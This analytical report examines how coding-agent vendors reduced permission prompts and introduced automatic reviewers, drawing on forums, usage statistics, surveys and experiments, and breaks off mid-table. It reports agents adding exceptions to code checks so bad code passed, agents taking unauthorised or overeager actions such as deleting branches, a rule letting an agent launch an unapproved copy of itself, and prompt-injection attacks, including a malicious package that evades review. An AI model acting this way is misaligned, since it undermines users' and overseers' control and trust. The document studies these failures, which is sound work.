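Some users want fewer interruptions without giving the agent more permissions. In *Disable permissions ask in sandbox*, Hedi_Ghediri asked Cursor for a mode that never prompts. If the sandbox blocked a command, the command would fail and the agent would have to find another way. A Cursor employee replied that the interactive tool couldn't do this, but an unattended run could.

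Other users asked for permissions that expire or apply only in one place. *Granular approval options for terminal commands and MCP tool calls* proposes separate choices for one session, one project and every project. In *Allow current chat to run all commands*, a user wanted to keep reviewing Python commands in general but let them run without approval during a single chat about extracting data from documents. A permission limited to that chat would remove dozens of prompts without creating a rule that the user might later forget.

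In *Serious permissions model for auto-run commands*, a developer wanted the agent to run tests without asking but considered Cursor's allow list too dangerous to use. The developer feared that a rule allowing `cd`, which only changes folder, would also permit a longer line that began with `cd` and went on to alter cloud infrastructure. By December 2025, according to the employee who answered jrista, Cursor checked each command in such a line separately. If it already did so when the developer wrote the post, the fear was mistaken, but the developer also complained that Cursor had not clearly described how the list worked.

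### Users who want more prompts

Users also cite rival products when they want more confirmation prompts. In *How to get Codex to ask for approval before making any changes*, a user wanted a choice like Claude Code's between approving edits and accepting them automatically, and thought an earlier version of Codex had offered it. A volunteer pointed to the approval settings and the issue tracker. Developers cited Claude Code for both its bypass mode and its prompts, which suggests that a vendor can compete by offering a wide choice of modes.

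hani3, in *Codex Auto-Editing Files Without Permission in VS Code*, complained that Codex used to request confirmation and now changed files directly, which hani3 considered unsafe. A reply signed "Mark G." called this "definitely concerning behavior" and asked for a session log. hani3 couldn't supply one, because the command for sending it wasn't available in the VS Code extension. There may have been no fault to find, since Codex's usual settings allow edits inside the project without approval.

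In *Cursor CLI*, a user asked why Cursor's command-line tool changed code without asking for permission. Another participant answered that Cursor edits code directly by design, because developers can restore it with git, whereas a command might destroy important information. The first user then asked about uncommitted changes, which git can't restore in the same way, and asked whether any other command-line coding tool changed code without permission.

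A later participant, who was evaluating Cursor for a company, reported that secondary agents running on weaker models had added exceptions to the project's automatic code checks. Poor code then passed, and developers noticed only several commits later. This user wanted to approve edits so they could stop the agent before the damage spread. One evaluator doesn't represent business customers in general, but the complaint fits the prediction that companies able to see a risk will ask for stricter controls.

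Users who want settings to work as labelled are sometimes also asking for more prompts. In April 2026 or soon after, Akrm_Al-Hakimi reported in *Cursor keeps forcing auto-accept when in agent mode* that Cursor edited files without asking, even under "Ask Every Time". An employee first explained that the setting covered only terminal commands and calls to outside tools. Akrm_Al-Hakimi pointed out that Cursor's own description of the setting included "file writes". The employee agreed that the expectation was valid and promised to raise it with the team so that Cursor would change either the behaviour or the description. In May, Cursor stopped offering the setting to new users.

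### Why views and replies are poor measures of demand

Counts from the forums seem to offer a way to compare the demand for fewer prompts with the demand for more. These are the figures for five threads in spring 2026:

| Thread | Replies | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Codex asks for approval despite full access | 27 | 33,885 |
| Antigravity ignores its allow list | 49 | 4,832 |
| Codex asks for too many confirmations | 7 | 1,256 |
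| How to make Codex ask before changes | 3 | 949 |
| Antigravity ignores "Always run" | 7 | 216 |

The complaint about too many confirmations has about 1.3 times as many views as the request for more (1,256 against 949). Both threads concern Codex's ordinary behaviour, so comparing them is fairer than using the full-access thread, which has about 36 times as many views as the one from the user who wanted Codex to ask first. The full-access thread concerns a fault and contains several possible fixes, so anyone searching for a solution might open it. View counts don't measure support, since one person can view a thread many times and a reader may disagree with it.

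Reply counts are no more reliable. The main Antigravity thread has nearly twice as many replies as the Codex full-access thread but a seventh of the views. Some replies are standard messages from Google, and links to one unofficial fix appear in at least six Antigravity threads, several with a request to star it on GitHub.

One Antigravity user listed 18 extensions that supposedly dealt with the prompts, the most popular with 288,144 downloads. Downloads may be stronger evidence than thread views, since installing an extension takes more effort than reading a thread. But adding up the totals would count some people several times, because users who found that one extension didn't work tried others. One participant in shteren's thread had tried "every auto accept plugin under the sun".

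Neither people who are content with their prompts nor people who have already left for another product have much reason to post. The number of complaints therefore can't show what share of users want fewer prompts or how many switch because of them. Even when users announce that they are leaving, their reasons can be unclear. After version 1.22.2 came out, one Antigravity user confirmed that Google had fixed the prompts, then wrote that it was their last day and they were moving to Cursor.

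## What vendors say about cutting prompts and about their rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI, Cursor and Microsoft have explained in launch posts, engineering accounts and documentation why they let agents work with fewer prompts. They cite tired users, long jobs and higher output, and all but Microsoft also argue that letting a second model decide makes most users safer. None of them says in these sources that a rival's behaviour influenced a permission default.

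### Long jobs

All four companies mention long-running, unsupervised work. When Anthropic announced Claude Code's new default in August 2026, it said auto mode made it more practical to leave models built for long-running work, such as Claude Opus 5, alone for hours. This is a commercial reason, since a model's ability to work for hours is hard to sell if the agent keeps stopping. Trębacz and colleagues complained that a team of expert agents could not halt production every few minutes to ask whether it may contact google.com. GitHub said the VS Code release that added `/yolo` made agents practical for longer and more complex tasks.

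When Google introduced Antigravity, it promised that the agent could write a feature, launch the application and test it in a browser "without synchronous human intervention". VentureBeat reported that businesses were demanding more from asynchronous agents, which work while the developer does something else. In early 2026, Antigravity's users were still complaining about prompts they had switched off, so launch promises don't reliably predict how often a product interrupts.

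### The argument that prompts make people less safe

Gomes and McPeak wrote that asking too often "creates its own safety problem". Cursor had made a related argument when it introduced its sandbox. It said in *Agent Sandboxing* that it had seen users write allow rules for `zsh`, which can run any command, and for `find`, which looks harmless but can delete files. Cursor decided to build a sandbox instead of a very detailed system of rules, and said the sandbox would also reduce the number of interactions per task.

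OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with `python`. Their favourite discovery was a settings file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which let the agent start another copy of itself that ran without approvals.

The general argument is older than Auto-review. In December 2025, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, discussed a different tool, an AI model that looks for bugs in finished code. They argued that people bypass slow or noisy defences, and wrote that "Safety requires adoption". They therefore wanted the tool to report the findings that maximise

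P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

The first term is the chance that a warning is right, multiplied by the cost it saves. The other terms are the cost of checking the warning and the expected damage from a false alarm. OpenAI accepted that the tool would miss somewhat more bugs so that developers would trust its warnings.

A similar calculation works for a permission prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one command in a thousand would waste five hours of the user's time and that each prompt interrupts the user for ten seconds. A user who catches every dangerous command saves an average of 18 seconds per prompt, so the prompts are worth the interruption. A user who catches one in four saves only 4.5 seconds and is better off without them. But if the same accident also takes 45 hours from the employer's customers, this careless user's prompts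 save 45 seconds each, nearly all of it for other people. A vendor that judges a safeguard by whether users keep it on doesn't count the time saved for those people.

Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* also lists approval fatigue among the practical limits of relying on approvals, along with prompt injection and the difficulty of interpreting commands correctly. But it recommends a different solution, a sandbox that "complements approval checks rather than replacing them", although VS Code's terminal sandbox was still off by default in August. Microsoft makes no safety claim for bypass mode, and its *Explore Agentic Development* tells users who choose that mode, "You've removed the security prompts".

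Microsoft accepts that approval fatigue exists but still asks the user, so fatigue can't fully explain why Anthropic and Cursor let a second model decide by default. Those two companies may have trusted their reviewer models more, or cared more about long jobs.

### How Anthropic's comparison changed

In March 2026, Anthropic offered auto mode as a safer alternative to `--dangerously-skip-permissions` but still recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. In its engineering account, Anthropic said auto mode was meant for people who already skipped permissions, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. It said auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure.

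By August, Anthropic was comparing auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts, and said auto mode had matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. The announcement does not repeat the advice about isolated environments. In October, Anthropic extended the auto mode default to new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

The new comparison is reasonable for a default, since a default mostly affects ordinary users, and by August Anthropic had strengthened the classifier and tested it much more. But the new default also applied to some developers who had never chosen a mode and were reading their prompts carefully. Anthropic had earlier called auto mode "arguably a regression" for this group.

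The company also cites better models as a reason for cutting prompts. In July, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team spoke to Willison (2026) in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. Wu recalled reading every prompt extremely carefully when Claude Code first came out, and often refusing. Wu said the team had been able to delegate more with each generation of models.

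### What they say about rivals

Neither Wu nor Shihipar mentioned a competitor's prompts. Wu said Anthropic first gives new features to its own staff and some early customers, and releases only those that reach a set number of active users and a set level of retention (the share of people who keep using them). Employees who dislike a feature's prompts can keep it from being released, just as customers can. Anthropic could therefore have moved away from prompts because they were unpopular, without looking at any rival.

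Wu also said that Anthropic had been using auto mode internally since January 2026. OpenAI released its automatic reviewer in April, Cursor in May and Microsoft in July, so none of those launches can have given Anthropic the idea. The August default was a separate decision made after Cursor's launch, so it could have been a response to Cursor.

This is one interview with one company's staff. Product leads at OpenAI, Cursor or Microsoft may have spoken about rivals elsewhere.

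The advertising contains a stronger sign of imitation. On 23 April, OpenAI (2026) announced that Auto-review let Codex "work longer with fewer approvals and safer execution". Five weeks later, Cursor introduced its own Auto-review as a way to "work for longer with fewer approval prompts and safer execution". The shared name may be a coincidence, but two companies are much less likely to choose almost the same wording by chance. Somebody at Cursor had very probably read OpenAI's announcement. This is evidence of how Cursor wrote its launch note, and perhaps of how it chose the name, but it does little to explain why Cursor built the reviewer or made it the default.

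The only other remark of this kind came from the Cursor employee who accepted a forum user's comparison with Claude in a discussion about an option.

A vendor's silence about its rivals is weak evidence that they didn't influence it, because a company gains nothing by announcing that it copied one. If a vendor influenced by a rival would admit it publicly one time in twenty, a reader who initially thought such influence 50% likely should still think it about 49% likely after hearing no admission.

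Vendors usually name their own bypass mode as the alternative. Anthropic compares auto mode with skipping permissions, and OpenAI compares Auto-review with Full Access. Developers tired of the prompts could turn them off in seconds without leaving the product, so vendors may have worried less about losing these customers than about what would happen once the prompts were off.

### Advertised gains in output

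In August, Anthropic reported that Team and Enterprise users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories Anthropic published the same day, adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default.

The second figure measures convenience, and an increase was certain because auto mode exists to remove interruptions. The size of the increase depends on what counts as an interruption, which Vorwerck doesn't define. If an agent used to stop nine times an hour, eight times for approval and once to ask what the user wanted, removing every approval would give a ninefold increase. OpenAI claims roughly 200 times fewer stops but counts only stops for human approval, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show that Codex improved more.

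Self-selection could produce the 25% figure even if auto mode had no effect. Auto mode was optional on both plans when Anthropic published the figure, although administrators could choose it for their staff. Developers who already gave agents a lot of work had the most to gain by turning it on, so those who did may have differed from other developers beforehand.

Suppose that heavy users ship ten pull requests a week and light users five, and that auto mode changes neither number. If half of auto mode users are heavy users but only a fifth of everyone else, the averages are:

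- auto mode users: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5
- everyone else: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6

In that case, auto mode users would ship 25% more even if auto mode had no effect. The figure could also understate what a developer gains by leaving Manual mode if the comparison group includes people in bypass mode, who see no prompts either.

Some of Vorwerck's customers are enthusiastic adopters. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually has three or four sessions open at a time and once left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., then found three pull requests in the morning. Martin Emde of the software company Gusto had started 2,425 sessions since December, about ten a day. That count begins more than two months before Anthropic released auto mode to the public, so Emde may well have been a heavy user before then.

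Anthropic could separate the effect of auto mode from differences in who chooses it by making it the default for a random half of new users and comparing that whole half, including those who switched back, with the other half. Even then, the number of pull requests wouldn't show whether the changes were useful or how many needed repair.

Zhou's story is better evidence of demand for automated review than of productivity. Nuro's engineers hated the prompts, but for security and legal reasons the company considered it too dangerous to skip them. It wanted a reviewer, and reached that idea without a vendor's help. Before auto mode came out, Zhou had begun to build a substitute that sent each pending action to a small model, approved routine actions about 90% of the time, and passed sensitive ones to a person on Slack.

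The customers in these stories also kept some prompts. Zhou returns to approving each step when Claude comments on a colleague's code. Chad Kunsman at Gusto checks commands by hand when working on production systems, and Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Vendors have also tended to keep prompts for actions like these, which affect others or are hard to undo.

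Cursor's main comparison mixes two units, chats and actions. Gomes and McPeak compare their figure of 7% of chats interrupted at least once with the roughly 40% of actions that some enterprise customers had previously seen blocked. A chat contains many actions, so the comparison may understate the improvement for those customers. If each action in a 20-action chat had a 40% chance of being blocked, at least one block would be almost certain. But Gomes and McPeak chose those customers as an illustration, and a blocked action does not always interrupt the user.

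### Safety as a selling point

In its August announcement, Anthropic also advertised a safety advantage over OpenAI. In a prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no attack succeeded against Claude in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. Shihipar told Willison that auto mode was where being an AI safety company was "really paying off". Shihipar also advised companies against building their own Slack assistants, partly because so many attackers could reach them, and credited auto mode with making Anthropic's own assistant, Claude Tag, work.

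This is competition on safety, which the race model leaves out. A published comparison gives buyers information they can't get from an afternoon's trial, and it gives OpenAI a commercial reason to improve its score. If buyers respond to such comparisons, vendors gain by spending on safeguards even when they bear little of the harm from accidents.

Vendors gain most from spending on whatever the test measures. Anthropic compared itself with Codex on prompt injection but not on overeager actions. At launch, its classifier had missed real overeager actions about three times as often as synthetic attempts to send data out. Anthropic may have left overeager actions out of the comparison because realistic examples are harder to collect. Buyers still can't learn from the comparison which product is less likely to take an overeager action such as deleting the wrong database.

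A published test may also miss some attacks. Willison described a malicious package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests. The program that fetches them is hostile and sends out all the data it can reach, but the command looks like routine setup. Willison did not see how any version of auto mode could stop this, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

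Vendors talk more about control when they address larger customers. GitHub presented the setting that blocks bypass mode as its first "governance capability" of this kind, and Anthropic promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default. A purchasing department can confirm that such a control exists, but it can't readily find out how often the reviewer approves something harmful, how good the unreviewed edits are, or how much accidents harm people outside the company.

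A vendor can also truthfully advertise that its agent does less damage per hour and runs for longer, even if total damage has increased. If a reviewer halves the damage an agent does per hour, but the user now leaves the agent running for three hours instead of one, total damage rises by half.

### How much weight the statements deserve

Vendors know their motives better than outsiders do, but a company that removed prompts only to please customers would probably still describe the change as a safety gain. Readers therefore can't tell from the announcement alone whether the company wanted to improve safety or please customers.

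Like Anthropic's argument about approval fatigue, OpenAI's point about impractical defences came months before the company released Auto-review, so OpenAI did not invent it to excuse a later change.

Vendors' admissions that could put customers off deserve more trust than their praise for their own products. Anthropic called the rate at which its reviewer missed overeager actions at launch "the honest number", and Cursor and OpenAI published warnings about their own reviewers. These remarks are good evidence that the reviewers make dangerous mistakes, but not of why a company changed its default.

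Spoken claims warrant more caution. Wu told Willison in July that Anthropic had "pretty much mitigated every attack", but added that auto mode didn't catch everything. In Apollo Research's tests, some attacks still got past the strengthened classifier, which supports the second remark.

Readers can also check a vendor's stated reason against what it does. In mid-2026, Cursor began adding a pre-ticked "Enable Auto-review" box to its prompts, so users who approved one command could change their permission mode for all later ones. In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a Cursor employee defended this as safer for most people on the allowlist, who "simply click Run on every command". The employee accepted that the user who had complained didn't do this, but Cursor had ticked the box for that user too. In *Run mode not respected*, Cursor's staff told Boudreaux that the box was an "intentional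 nudge" and conceded that it wasn't clear enough about consent.

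## What usage data and developer surveys show

Usage data can show whether people approve nearly every prompt, as the Cursor employee said allowlist users do, and surveys can show how closely people say they read prompts before approving them. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and describe Claude Code.

### How many users skip the prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), published a month before auto mode was released, compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

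Anthropic thinks that beginners approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It also notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so automatic approval may have risen partly because users gradually adjusted the settings to their preferences. Anthropic says experienced users may also interrupt more often because they give the agent harder tasks.

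The two groups may also consist of different kinds of people. The approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Few casual users work at that rate, and people who disliked the tool would have stopped using it long before.

Interrupting an agent is a weaker safeguard than refusing a confirmation prompt, because the agent has already started. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Those interruptions help redirect the work, but they come too late to prevent damage the agent has already done, such as emptying a database.

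The February study also found that long unattended runs were rare in Claude Code. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and in early January only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes, although those longest turns had nearly doubled in length since the autumn.

In August, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which turns off confirmation prompts. The share of users who turned them off could be different, because frequent users account for more sessions. In a hypothetical case where 10% of users run 30 sessions a week, always starting in bypass mode, and everyone else runs ten and never does, 25% of all sessions would start in bypass mode.

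Allow rules were more common. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had a rule for everything run by an interpreter such as Python, which permits nearly as much. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, almost everyone who made a rule allowed nearly any command, while in the second, about 24% of active users had such a rule. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week, and at that pace it would have passed 55% by the time the default changed in August.

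Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This is its broadest figure and the hardest to interpret, because someone who once exempted `npm test` counts the same as someone who never sees a prompt.

Trębacz and colleagues give no percentage for the "sizable minority" of OpenAI staff who exempted every `python` command, so we can't compare the two products' rates. But these users wrote rules to avoid the remaining prompts even though the sandbox already eliminated most of them. Such rules also remove more protection in Codex, because they let commands run outside the sandbox.

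### What a 97% approval rate can mean

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but says such a high rate suggests that many users click by reflex. The rate isn't enough to establish this without a count of the requests that users should have refused. In the invented example below, three users each see 1,000 prompts and refuse 30.

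| | Dangerous requests | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| User B | 10 | 5 | 25 | 50% |
| User C | 1 | 0 | 30 | 100% |

All three users approve 97% of prompts, but user A makes no mistakes and user C misses the only dangerous request. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it examines, yet it caught about nine in ten overeager actions in tests by Trębacz and colleagues.

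A change in the approval rate is also hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., 2026) cites an earlier rate of 93% for Claude Code. If that figure and the later 97% measure the same thing, refusals fell from 7% of prompts to 3%. Users may have become more tired, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands worth refusing.

Anthropic's comparison with plans is better evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they don't approve everything they are shown. But a user may reject a safe plan because another approach suits the project better, whereas users rarely have a preferred alternative to a command like `npm test`. Some gap between the rejection rates for plans and commands would therefore exist even if everyone read every prompt.

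Ordinary usage data don't record which requests were dangerous, so they can't be used to measure carelessness. Anthropic ran a controlled experiment in which the dangerous commands were known, and testers caught fewer of them as they saw more confirmation prompts.

### What developers say about their own approvals

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They recruited people through professional contacts, Reddit and other social media, so the sample may overrepresent people with strong feelings about prompts.

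Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Yet 70.1% said elsewhere in the survey that they pay close attention to permissions, which suggests the answers depend a good deal on how the question is asked.

Fatigue came up often. A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher because people rarely like to admit this. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after enough similar requests. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of a faster tool.

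Time pressure had a similar effect. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work said they let the agent generate it, then tested and shipped the result without reading anything. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information.

Trust is a better reason than boredom to check less. Of respondents, 57.0% were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted from experience or reputation, and 31.8% watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably. Approval records look the same whether a user relaxes because the agent has been reliable or because they are bored. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn vendors not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. The same warning applies to statistics about "don't ask again".

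About three quarters of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than other requests, and 56.1% said they would never grant an agent full administrative rights. If people behave as they say, they could approve most requests and still handle the serious ones fairly carefully.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. The researchers surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, recruiting through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform. They asked about seven types of action, and 64% of people said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Even for destructive or privileged commands, at least a fifth of those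 who answered often did so.

People who often approve one type of action without close review seem more likely to do the same for other types. Of the people asked, 64% often did so for at least one of the seven types. If each person's answers about the types were unrelated, that figure would be about 81% even if every type had only the lowest rate, 21%.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents than among those who knew of none (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The result casts some doubt on the hope that informed buyers will insist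 on more care, though it doesn't show that hearing about accidents makes people careless.

Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as a habit rather than a mistake, since it can be sensible for familiar actions. They didn't ask about allow rules, so the survey doesn't distinguish people who have exempted every harmless command and see only the serious prompts from people who have no rules and see every prompt.

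Unlike forum posts, the surveys also give a rough idea of how many people want prompts. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of respondents refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. The sample is small enough that, even if it were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 31%. This minority is large enough to matter to a vendor choosing a default.

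### Why developers choose, combine and leave agents

Developers who disliked prompts had plenty of chances to switch tools in 2026. In February, Orosz (2026) wrote in *How 10 tech companies choose the next generation of dev tools* that almost every technology company seemed to be changing its tools. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) measures these shifts with a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, conducted between May and July. The January figures come from a separate survey of more than 10,000 developers, which JetBrains (2026) described in April.

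| Tool | Used at work, earlier | Used at work, May–July 2026 | Default for new sessions in that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% (January) | 39% | Asked before most edits and commands |
| Codex | 3% (January) | 16% | Worked in a sandbox and asked before leaving it |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% (a year before) | 21% | Asked the user |
| Cursor | 18% (January) | 12% | Auto-review for new users, from 29 May at the earliest |

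Claude Code more than doubled its share while it still asked by default before most edits and commands. Developers who chose it were willing to tolerate the prompts or turn them off. Google's Antigravity held steady at 6%, despite months of complaints that prompts kept appearing after users had turned them off. Codex prompted less often and grew proportionally faster than Claude Code, which fits the competition claim better, but it started from 3% and many more developers had heard of it by the summer. The report by JetBrains, which sells its own coding agents, does not give developers' reasons for switching.

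The figures show that Cursor was losing ground when it changed its default, which it did before Anthropic. That fits the prediction that a vendor falling behind will cut prompts first. Anthropic was well ahead and growing when it changed its default, so it had no obvious loss of users to stop, though a leader may still worry about a rival that has grown fivefold in half a year. Anthropic had also been the first of the four to offer an automatic reviewer, as the approval-fatigue explanation predicts for a vendor with good data on ignored prompts.

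*Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2026) is the largest source on what people say when they compare tools. It covers 14,714 posts from Cursor's forum, dated August 2023 to November 2025, and uses an AI model to sort most of them by topic. Sandboxes, allow lists and similar limits were the main topic of 120 posts (0.8%), compared with 1,395 for pricing and plans. Some complaints about prompts were probably sorted under other topics, such as modes and run controls (313 posts), but that topic and the limits together make up less than 3% of all posts.

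Only 103 posts compared Cursor mainly with other AI assistants or AI-based editors. Xue and colleagues report that people in these posts discussed the choice of models, pricing, flexibility and the overall quality of the AI's help. Posts comparing Cursor with ordinary VS Code focused more on whether familiar extensions and habits still worked. The data end before the changes of 2026, when agents ran longer and confirmation prompts may have mattered more. Still, threads that mention a rival's confirmation prompts seem to be a small part of the discussion.

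In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, where they work, from January to April 2026. The best predictor of who tried Copilot's command-line tool was whether colleagues already used it. Where more than a quarter of the engineers under the same second-level manager had used it in the previous two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high as where none had. This may be because similar engineers work near one another, not because colleagues influence each other. The analysis also didn't measure confirmation prompts, so it can't rule out that they affected adoption.

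Soon after that period, Microsoft announced that it would end Claude Code licences for most of its engineers and directed them to Copilot's tool. Those engineers had to switch agents regardless of what they thought of either agent's confirmation prompts.

Developers who have a choice often don't need to give up one agent to use another. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 91% used at least two agents and 74% at least three. A developer with both Claude Code and Codex installed can compare their confirmation prompts and give the long jobs to whichever interrupts less. The other agent's vendor then loses usage but keeps the customer, and a survey that asks only which tools people use at work wouldn't show this shift.

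Wu and colleagues came closest to asking what would win developers over when they asked for the one thing people would fix or add. Of the 97 usable answers, 58 were about reliability, such as getting the work right and remembering the project. Eleven were about limits on what the agent may do, a category that includes permissions and approval checkpoints. Some of those 11 may have wanted more checkpoints. One developer, answering a related question about autonomy, wanted to decide exactly what the agent could touch "without having to supervise every action", which is a request for both firmer limits and fewer prompts.

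None of these studies reports asking developers whether confirmation prompts made them choose or drop an agent. The forum threads show that users compare prompts, but the available evidence suggests that reliability, models, price and employers' decisions matter more when choosing an agent. Prompts could still have a modest effect, which might be enough to interest a vendor in a market where shares double in six months.

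### Would a vendor without rivals face the same problem?

By the time Anthropic published its February figures, at least a fifth of sessions already ran without manual approval, and none of the four vendors had released an automatic reviewer. Developers say they skip manual approval mostly because of fatigue, deadlines and growing trust, all of which would exist even if there were only one coding agent on the market.

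Some of the pressure comes from competition between developers, which would exist even if one company sold every coding agent. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half of the respondents sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who did so more readily also felt more pressure to keep up with others.

Vendors built most of the workarounds that users adopted, which weakens the argument that those workarounds are to blame. A vendor with no rivals could refuse to provide them, as Microsoft did when Windows users wanted to exempt programs from User Account Control. Refusing might not achieve much, though. When Antigravity's own setting for automatic approval failed, its users installed extensions that clicked the approval buttons for them.

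User workarounds explain why vendors added reviewers better than they explain why vendors changed the defaults. OpenAI left Auto-review optional, yet within about a week of its release, Auto-review accounted for most of the text that Codex's desktop app processed inside the company, according to Trębacz and colleagues. The users were OpenAI's own staff, and measuring by text gives long jobs more weight, but the figure suggests that people will switch to a reviewer even when it isn't the default.

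Anthropic's new default addresses one workaround, because auto mode sets aside the broad allow rules that many users had made. It does much less about bypass mode. Users who had already chosen a mode could keep it, including those behind the quarter of sessions that started in bypass mode.

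## What controlled experiments show about prompts and automatic reviewers

Controlled experiments provide miss rates, which usage data lack. Anthropic published a large experiment in August 2026, in its announcement of Claude Code's new default.

### People and auto mode on the same commands

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the prompt's text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

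| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic reports the figures 143, 937, 800 and 6, and the other figures follow by subtraction. The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. With this many testers, chance would move either percentage by only about two percentage points.

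Requiring a tester's approval as well as auto mode's would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were also less likely to notice the commands that got past auto mode.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers who had seen few prompts still missed about 83%. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment for the planted command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have differed from the others in some other way, such as clicking faster.

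Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught 100%. Auto mode's false-alarm rate at launch was 0.4% on real actions, so it doesn't block everything, though that figure describes an older version. Anthropic also doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it used only a few dozen, the 89% is based on much less evidence than 1,053 sessions would suggest.

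### Whether developers would do better on their own projects

The testers had little to lose because the codebase belonged to nobody. The practitioners studied by Salerno and colleagues said the importance of the task, the consequences of an action and the environment all affected how closely they checked. By that account, people should be least careful on a throwaway project. Payment could also have made the testers less careful if they mainly wanted to finish. However, knowing about the evaluation should have made them more careful.

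Developers aren't reliably more careful when the stakes are high. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. They reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

It isn't clear how many of the testers were developers. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text and, according to Willison, "paid developers" in the caption of its chart.

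Planting a single command per session is realistic in that dangerous commands are rare in ordinary work too. But the planted command did not arise from the agent's task, whereas real overeager actions often look like a sensible next step, as in the branch-deletion incident. This probably makes them harder for a person or a model to recognise. Auto mode's classifier missed 17% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's launch test.

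Anthropic also paid for the study and used the result to justify a change to its own product, which is a good reason to want a replication. But the gap is so wide that even a lot of bias would not explain all of it. If developers working on their own projects caught four times as many of the commands as these testers did, they would still catch only 54%.

### Tasks with unstated limits

Auto mode did far worse in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, a test that Zimo Ji and colleagues published in April 2026. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the limits of the agent's permission were not. The tasks involved deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services, and clearing out artifacts (files left behind by builds and experiments). The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorised ones.

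The 81% is a share of the unauthorised actions, not of all 253. The published rates imply these counts:

| Unauthorised actions | Number | Let through | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
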